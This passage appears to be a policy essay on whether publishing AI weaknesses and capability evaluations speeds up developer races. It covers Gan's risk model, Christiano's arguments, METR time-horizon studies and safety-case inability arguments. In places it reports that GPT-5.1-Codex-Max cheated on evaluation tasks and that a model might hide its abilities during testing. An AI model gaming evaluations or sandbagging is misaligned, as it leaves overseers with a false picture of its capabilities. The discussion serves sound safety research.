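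The bargain sometimes works only when the follower is a particular distance behind, which in one example is exactly two discoveries. A follower only one discovery behind would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. If the follower is three or more behind, the leader would rather race than keep sharing, because the follower is unlikely to catch up. But if the benefits of ordinary discoveries are small enough, a follower that is far behind gives up anyway.

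Paying the follower to stay out wouldn't work as well. Once the leader was far enough ahead, it could safely stop paying, and the follower would know this from the start. Sharing knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats.

Stafford and Trager compare this with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear energy. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have. Military alliances are also part of the reason so few have built them, and some critics think civilian help has spread knowledge useful for weapons.

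A researcher who publishes a weakness gives away knowledge without getting any promise in return, and nobody can withhold that knowledge from a follower that cheats. Publication can also change how far a follower is behind the leader, which affects whether the two can reach a bargain. In the example, publication that helped a follower by the equivalent of one discovery would make a bargain possible with a follower three discoveries behind, but would rule one out with a follower two behind.

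Complete openness could remove the need for a bargain. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that if every company immediately published every finding that makes models more capable, none could get ahead. Research at one company would also speed up all the others, so each company would have to take into account the full danger its research added. In Gan's model, the companies would then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together.

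Publishing weaknesses falls far short of this because companies would still keep their methods secret. Gan says that even actual open-source releases fall short, because they come late and companies keep some research private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings too. This is a large omission because several of the strongest followers are Chinese.

### Repairs that nobody can recall

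When a follower repairs a weakness and releases the new weights, the improvement spreads beyond the companies in the race. The follower can't withdraw it later if it turns out to be dangerous, and nobody can monitor all the copies from one place. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month.

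How much publicizing a weakness helps spread dangerous capabilities depends on the weakness. Teaching a model to count mugs doesn't help criminals much, but some weaknesses prevent models from completing dangerous tasks. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 32 steps, and a model gets each step right 93% of the time. If its errors are independent, it completes the whole attack about 10% of the time. Raising its success rate per step to 97% would increase that to about 38%. A published explanation of why agents lose track during long tasks could contribute to such an improvement even if it doesn't mention hacking.

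Releasing a model adds less danger if people can already download one that is equally capable. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release in August 2025. On questions about the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biology, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. But DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download, did about as well. The first release to make a dangerous ability freely available therefore adds the most danger.

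Safety repairs spread through open weights too. If a follower publishes a model that resists planted instructions, every business that builds on it gets the protection, and other researchers can study and improve the repair. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among the benefits of open weights that more people can test a model for vulnerabilities. It also says that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous.

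Safety repairs are more likely to last when they protect the person running the model. That person has good reason to keep a model's resistance to planted instructions, but may want to remove its refusal to help with weapons, which protects other people from them. Anyone with the weights can train such refusals away, so a malicious user can keep a follower's improvements in capability and discard its improvements in refusing harmful requests.

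This gives researchers a reason to treat the two kinds of flaw differently. Publishing a way to protect users from hijacked agents should make open-weight models safer for most people, but a method that makes agents more dependable at long tasks may help honest and malicious users equally. Better refusals won't reliably undo the resulting harm.

### How a leader can use its lead

A leader that is six months ahead can spend up to six months on extra safety work and still release first. If publication helps followers catch up by one month, the leader has five months for that work, and defenders have less time to repair their systems.

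Gan estimates how much extra time could reduce the risk of catastrophe in a hypothetical scenario. Three companies race from a model that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. The race takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes the 75% figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Slowing all three companies so that they finish 12 months later would reduce the risk to 47%. At first, each month of delay lowers the risk by about two percentage points. In a milder version with a 25% risk, the first month lowers it by only a little over one point.

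These benefits come entirely from safety research that continues during the delay. If companies learned nothing about safety in the extra time, slowing down would make matters worse in Gan's scenario, because the world would spend longer with dangerous models. A lead therefore improves safety only if the leader uses it to find and fix problems.

In Gan's scenario, a company six months ahead of two equally matched rivals has about a 44% chance of winning commercial leadership, which would drop to 33% if it used the whole lead for caution. Caution by one company also reduces the risk much less than caution by all three. If one company almost stops its capability research, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If all three almost stopped, it would fall to 6%.

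Other leading developers limit how cautious a company can be more than followers do. Even if the best open-weight models are six months behind, Anthropic can't spend six months on extra tests without risking its position, because OpenAI and Google might overtake it within weeks. The leaders could use their shared lead over followers for safety work only if they agreed to wait together. That lead would then limit how long they could all wait without being overtaken, so a publication that shortened it would leave them less time for safety work.

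### A larger lead or less concentrated power

Most of these models give some support to people who want leaders to keep a larger lead. More time helps if someone uses it well, and having fewer serious competitors usually reduces the pressure. In Gan's main scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 53% with two racing companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. A follower that becomes a leader adds another competitor, which might make it harder for the others to agree on restraint, and any agreement would have to include the newcomer.

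Leading developers have recently shown some interest in restraint. Fudenberg and Koh recount that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon voiced support. If they mean it, a shared lead over followers gives them time to act on it.

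Others think the larger danger is that a few companies or governments will control the most powerful technology in the world. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) lists as a benefit of open weights that they let more people develop, evaluate and govern AI, instead of only a small set of powerful countries and laboratories. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that without open weights, poorer regions could miss out on AI's benefits. Fudenberg and Koh note that some critics of the proposed slowdown warn that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits.

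The race models can't settle this disagreement because they leave out most of what these critics fear. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and somewhat less to its rivals. The model doesn't count the billions of people who belong to no team. Someone who thinks unchecked power in one company's hands would be a disaster would have to count some wins as disasters even when the AI causes no accident. For that person, a narrower gap between developers might be worth some extra risk of an accident.

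There is little evidence for the assumptions behind wanting either a larger or a smaller lead. People who want a larger lead have to trust the leader to use it for safety and not to abuse its power, while people who want a smaller one have to trust many more people with capable models or expect defenders to keep up with attackers.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which how openly a model is released depends on its demonstrated safety and the risks of its use. Researchers could then publish weaknesses more freely, because a follower that repaired a dangerous one would still have to show that its new model was safe enough before releasing the weights. However, the rules would have to bind every follower close to the frontier, because nobody could take back weights that one of them had released.

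### When the signal matters and when the know-how does

For most published weaknesses, the signal about the gap between companies is probably the smaller effect. Companies can already test each other's public models, and many do, so an outside account seldom changes what they believe about the gap. An account could matter if it showed that a supposedly distant rival was close, especially if the companies thought a small lead would decide the race. If they thought luck and later improvements would matter more, the same news should do little harm, and evidence of a wide gap could make a follower less tempted to gamble.

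Know-how from published weaknesses matters more when a follower can act on it and when fixing the weakness changes what people can do with the model. Even then, it has little effect on racing if the follower remains well behind several closely matched leaders. The effect is larger when the follower is about to catch up with them, or when governments see the contest as one between countries and care about the gap between the best American and Chinese models.

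Dangerous capabilities can spread regardless of who is racing whom, because a follower with no hope of catching the leaders can still release a model that makes a serious attack much easier. The case for withholding details is therefore strongest for the narrow group of weaknesses that currently prevent serious misuse, that a follower could repair with the published information but not soon without it, and that no freely available model has already overcome.

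## What policymakers, users and safety researchers gain

A published weakness may matter most to people who can't fix it themselves. An official deciding whether to regulate a model and a shopkeeper who wants it to count stock have no engineers to work on its failures, but both can act on knowing what it can't do. Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that the benefit to such people far outweighs the harm from speeding developers up.

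Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, wrote the essay at the request of ARC Evals, the group that later became METR. He had encouraged the group's work from early on, so he wasn't a neutral judge. He wanted researchers to publish test tasks, scores and frank descriptions of what AI agents do well and badly. He also favored publishing small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results. When the group described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude that summer, it left out the transcripts and the details of its agents. Christiano thought it should eventually share much more.

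### Who learns from a published test

Christiano argued that people who work with language models every day already have a good feel for what the models can do, so written results mostly help everyone else.

METR's time horizon is a good test of this claim. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. Before METR introduced the measure in 2025, researchers kept having to replace tests that models had mastered, and they couldn't compare scores on the old tests with scores on the new ones. METR put tasks of a few seconds and tasks of several hours on one scale, which gave outsiders a six-year trend line they couldn't have worked out alone. But Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says many readers took the line as confirmation that AI would be able to replace most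 workers within five years, which METR's study hadn't shown.

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic fits Christiano's claim better. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but thezvi noted that the report led many readers to expect faster progress and that METR's own team had been surprised.

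METR could tell outsiders this only because Anthropic let it examine unreleased models. As thezvi points out, someone who saw only the public models could have argued that the pace hadn't changed apart from one jump. Researchers who test public models can't warn policymakers about that kind of change, however good their tests are. Leading developers also learn from outsiders, especially about strange or harmful behaviour, so Christiano's claim holds better for what models can do than for how they behave.

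### How far to trust an agent

Users can apply some published results immediately. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, but it succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from the same period, had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes and managed about 30 minutes at 80%. A customer who saw only the headline figures would think Opus was much more capable, when there was hardly any difference between the two for work that needed an 80% success rate.

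METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also helps users decide when to stop retrying a task. Of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always completed about a third, never completed another third, and sometimes completed the rest. If "sometimes" means half the time, then after two failures there is an 80% chance that GPT-5 will never complete the task, and a third attempt has only a 10% chance of working.

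These figures come from tidy tasks with clear goals. METR has found that agents generally do worse in messier settings. Some agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when they had to stock a vending machine.

### Whether clear evidence changes policy

Christiano expected clear evidence to influence policymakers more than investors. Many people were already pushing AI forward as hard as they could and running short of computing power and trained scientists, so a little more excitement would make little difference. He thought that governments and companies' safety policies depended more on a clear, widely shared view of what models could do. He made an exception for major warning shots, such as an AI system taking over a data centre, which could change policy without any tests.

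In 2026, events seem to have influenced people more than test scores did. Several high-profile hacking incidents involving AI agents prompted Dario Amodei to call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump disagreed with him. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, according to KSL, so better public evidence hasn't yet produced agreement on what to do.

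Measurements are more likely to affect a decision when someone has already promised to act on them. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. After reading METR's report, Ajeya Cotra of METR judged, in a comment that thezvi reproduces, that the company appeared to have crossed it already. Supporters of public tests hope for something similar in regulation. An official who doubts that AI will become dangerous might still agree today on a test result that would justify new rules. This depends on officials knowing what would change their minds, which people are often bad at predicting.

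The comparison with investors is harder to check because nobody knows how much money published tests have attracted to AI. Rising scores that worry officials may also encourage investors.

### A day now for half a day later

Even if publication speeds up AI, Christiano thought that progress would later slow and offset part of the speedup, because developers who make the easy improvements early have fewer left to make. He guessed that speeding up progress by one day through better language-model agents would slow it by half a day later, and he found anything from 0 to 0.9 days plausible.

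He also thought that a day later on is worth more, because researchers will be able to study more dangerous systems directly and governments will be paying more attention. If $c$ is the share of a day that comes back and $w$ is how many times as valuable a later day is, the net effect of bringing progress forward by one day is

$$cw-1.$$

If half a day is returned and later days are worth twice as much, the net gain is zero. If later days are worth four times as much, the world gains the equivalent of one present day. If no time is returned, the world loses a day, however much later days are worth.

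Christiano's half-day estimate applied to agents in 2023, when he thought they might be getting far less investment than larger models. For AI progress as a whole he put the figure at zero, since speeding up everything by a day makes everything happen a day sooner. Agents have since become one of the leading developers' main products, so by his reasoning, improving them should now give back less time than it did then.

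There is also little sign yet of the later slowdown. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles to further progress over the next 12 months, although Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR had little confidence in this conclusion and changed its view of the obstacles several times. METR also attributed roughly 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If better agents help build still better agents, a day brought forward now might bring more progress forward later. Christiano allowed that $c$ could be negative. At $c=-0.2$ and $w=2$, for example, the loss would be 1.4 days. But progress in 2026 might have been even faster if developers hadn't already made some of the easy improvements, and nobody can observe that alternative.

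Christiano estimated that the overall benefits of sharing information were 5 to 10 times the harm from faster progress, and called this "a wild guess". It rested partly on another rough estimate, that a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could cut the risk by tens of percent. If he overestimated the benefits and underestimated the harm, each by a factor of two, the ratio falls to between 1.25 and 2.5, and publication is still worthwhile. If he was wrong by a factor of three on both, the ratio falls to between about 0.6 and 1.1, and publication may not be worthwhile.

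Later evidence has weakened one of his supporting arguments. He thought better agents might improve safety because they would work through steps that people could follow, and that they might become as useful as humans before anyone saw serious cheating. METR has since had to correct its results for cheating. If it had counted the runs in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated as successes, the model's time horizon would have been 3 hours 50 minutes instead of 2 hours 42 minutes. But his main case doesn't depend on this argument, because someone who thinks better agents are dangerous can still accept that the public needs to know what agents can do.

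Most of Christiano's colleagues seem to have agreed with him at the time. In a September 2023 survey of senior people working to reduce the risks of AI, 25 of 30 respondents favoured or leaned towards funding better measurements of what language models can do, and one leaned against it. Eleven said they felt torn. Christiano was one of the 30, and another 17 people didn't reply.

### Tests that developers train towards

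Machine-learning researchers improve a model largely by measuring it, changing something and measuring it again. Critics of public tests therefore argue that a new test gives developers a new target, whatever its creators intended.

Two people argued about this on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on a post about Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (bohaska, 2025) reported the company FutureHouse's finding that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

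The critic in the exchange said that people who want safe AI shouldn't spend their time measuring capabilities at all. The defender accepted that tests have drawbacks but thought decision makers needed to know how close AI was to enabling bioterrorism, cybercrime or automated AI research. The defender also thought that developers were unlikely to train their models towards bioterrorism or cybercrime, but that automated research was much riskier to measure. The critic replied that a dishonest company might train even towards harmful abilities, and that more honest ones would train towards ordinary biology and chemistry. The defender agreed that a general exam was worse in this respect than a test specific to malicious use. The critic then limited the objection to abilities that developers have some reason to want.

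That distinction is sensible. Hardly any customer will pay for better advice on bioweapons, but a company that builds AI wants automated AI research for itself. METR set out to warn people about automated research, but its tests include AI research tasks that reward good experiments, so it has also built a careful measure of progress towards automation. Hacking is harder to classify than the defender suggested, because companies also need to find flaws in their own software.

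Keeping the questions private solves only part of the problem. A developer that never sees the questions can still use its models' scores to choose between training methods. A high score can also show rivals which approach works. When OpenAI's reasoning models did well on hard tests such as FrontierMath, companies that had doubted the value of longer reasoning had good reason to reconsider, even if they had never seen the questions.

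Christiano answered that progress had come mainly from larger and more efficient models, not from detailed knowledge of their limits. He pointed to chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Several people discovered it independently within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, and OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. If people find useful ideas this easily, publishing another one makes little difference.

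That may be less true now. METR is confident that Anthropic's recent acceleration didn't come from faster growth in computing power, so better research may count for more than it did in 2023. Outsiders can't tell whether any of that research drew on published accounts of weaknesses, because Anthropic removed the details of what was speeding it up.

Models also reach top scores on most tests within months, and even very good tests stay useful for only a year or two, according to a discussion at Epoch AI. If policymakers write a test into a rule, every new model may pass it by the time the rule takes effect.

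### Showing that a model can't do harm

The simplest reason to think a model is safe is that it can't cause the harm in question. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) calls this an inability argument. To make one, testers list the ways people, or the model itself, might cause a catastrophe. They then design harmless proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them couldn't carry out the dangerous plans either.

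*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example for hacking. In one scenario, a technical person with no hacking expertise uses a model to find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tests for this risk with proxy tasks, which are exercises with planted flaws. If the person does worse than an apprentice in computer security even with the model's help, the developer can argue that the model doesn't make this kind of attack much more likely. The developer also has to explain why the exercises resemble real attacks and write down how the argument could be wrong.

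A model that fails the tasks once might still succeed with better instructions, or it might be hiding what it can do. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers to train the model on human demonstrations of the tasks and check that it still fails. They also want the model to be well short of the dangerous ability, since users may find better ways to run it after its release. The argument has to hold even if anyone can download the model and remove every restriction.

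Outsiders can check such an argument only if they know what the model failed at and how hard the testers tried to make it succeed. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with automated research, and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the company's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and how it framed its questions. METR also thought the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Six months later, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, while humans were still in charge of the research.

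METR's reviewers saw evidence that followers couldn't see. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions results of internal monitoring, the survey questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. A trusted reviewer can check a safety claim this way without giving every developer the details, but the public then has to trust much of what the reviewer says without being able to check it. KSL reports that METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models.

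### One limit, two readers

The details in METR's November 2025 study of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can both support a safety claim and help a rival. METR asked whether OpenAI's next six months of work might produce a model that could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or keep itself running without human help. In the worst case, it projected a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for either danger, so it considered the risk very low.

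The safety claim therefore depends on evidence that agents still fail at long tasks, so readers need to know how METR measured this. Seven of the test tasks were faulty, and removing them raised the time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. A faulty task on a leaderboard may only be unfair to one company, but here it makes a model look safer than it is. METR also tried the model with different scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the time horizon was below an hour in a preliminary comparison. METR relied on some assurances from OpenAI that it hadn't verified, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.

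Now imagine a follower whose best agent has a time horizon of one hour. From METR's account, its engineers learn that the choice of scaffold can matter more than twofold, that letting the agent write more than 5 million tokens per attempt adds little, and which day-long tasks still defeat the best agents. They build a better scaffold and double their agent's time horizon to two hours. If time horizons otherwise double every four months, the faster of two trends that METR considered, the follower would have needed

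$$4\log_2 20\approx 17.3$$

months to reach 20 hours. It now needs about 13.3.

OpenAI's model is no more dangerous than before, but the follower has four fewer months in which it can honestly say its own model is too weak to be dangerous. After that, a developer with closed weights can still argue that its restrictions and monitoring prevent harm, or that its model behaves reliably. Clymer and colleagues treat secure weights as a condition of both arguments, so a company that lets anyone download its model can't make either. Goemans and colleagues add that because a developer can't recall an open model, it has to consider future risks more thoroughly before releasing it.

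The margin in November 2025 was wide enough that METR could have published little more than the time horizon and readers would still have had good reason to believe its conclusion. As models get closer to a dangerous ability, a few faulty tasks or a better scaffold could change that conclusion. Outsiders then need more detail, but a follower that uses the same detail is also closer to the danger. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

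Inability arguments will eventually stop working for the most capable models. Clymer and colleagues expect a model that could automate half of all mental work, by economic value, to have some dangerous abilities. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) warns that the alternative arguments still lack established methods and that the stakes will probably be higher when developers come to depend on these arguments. Outsiders checking a leader's safety claims will then need evidence about its safeguards more than lists of what its model can't do. This evidence would help followers less in building a more capable model, though some of it could help people get around the safeguards.
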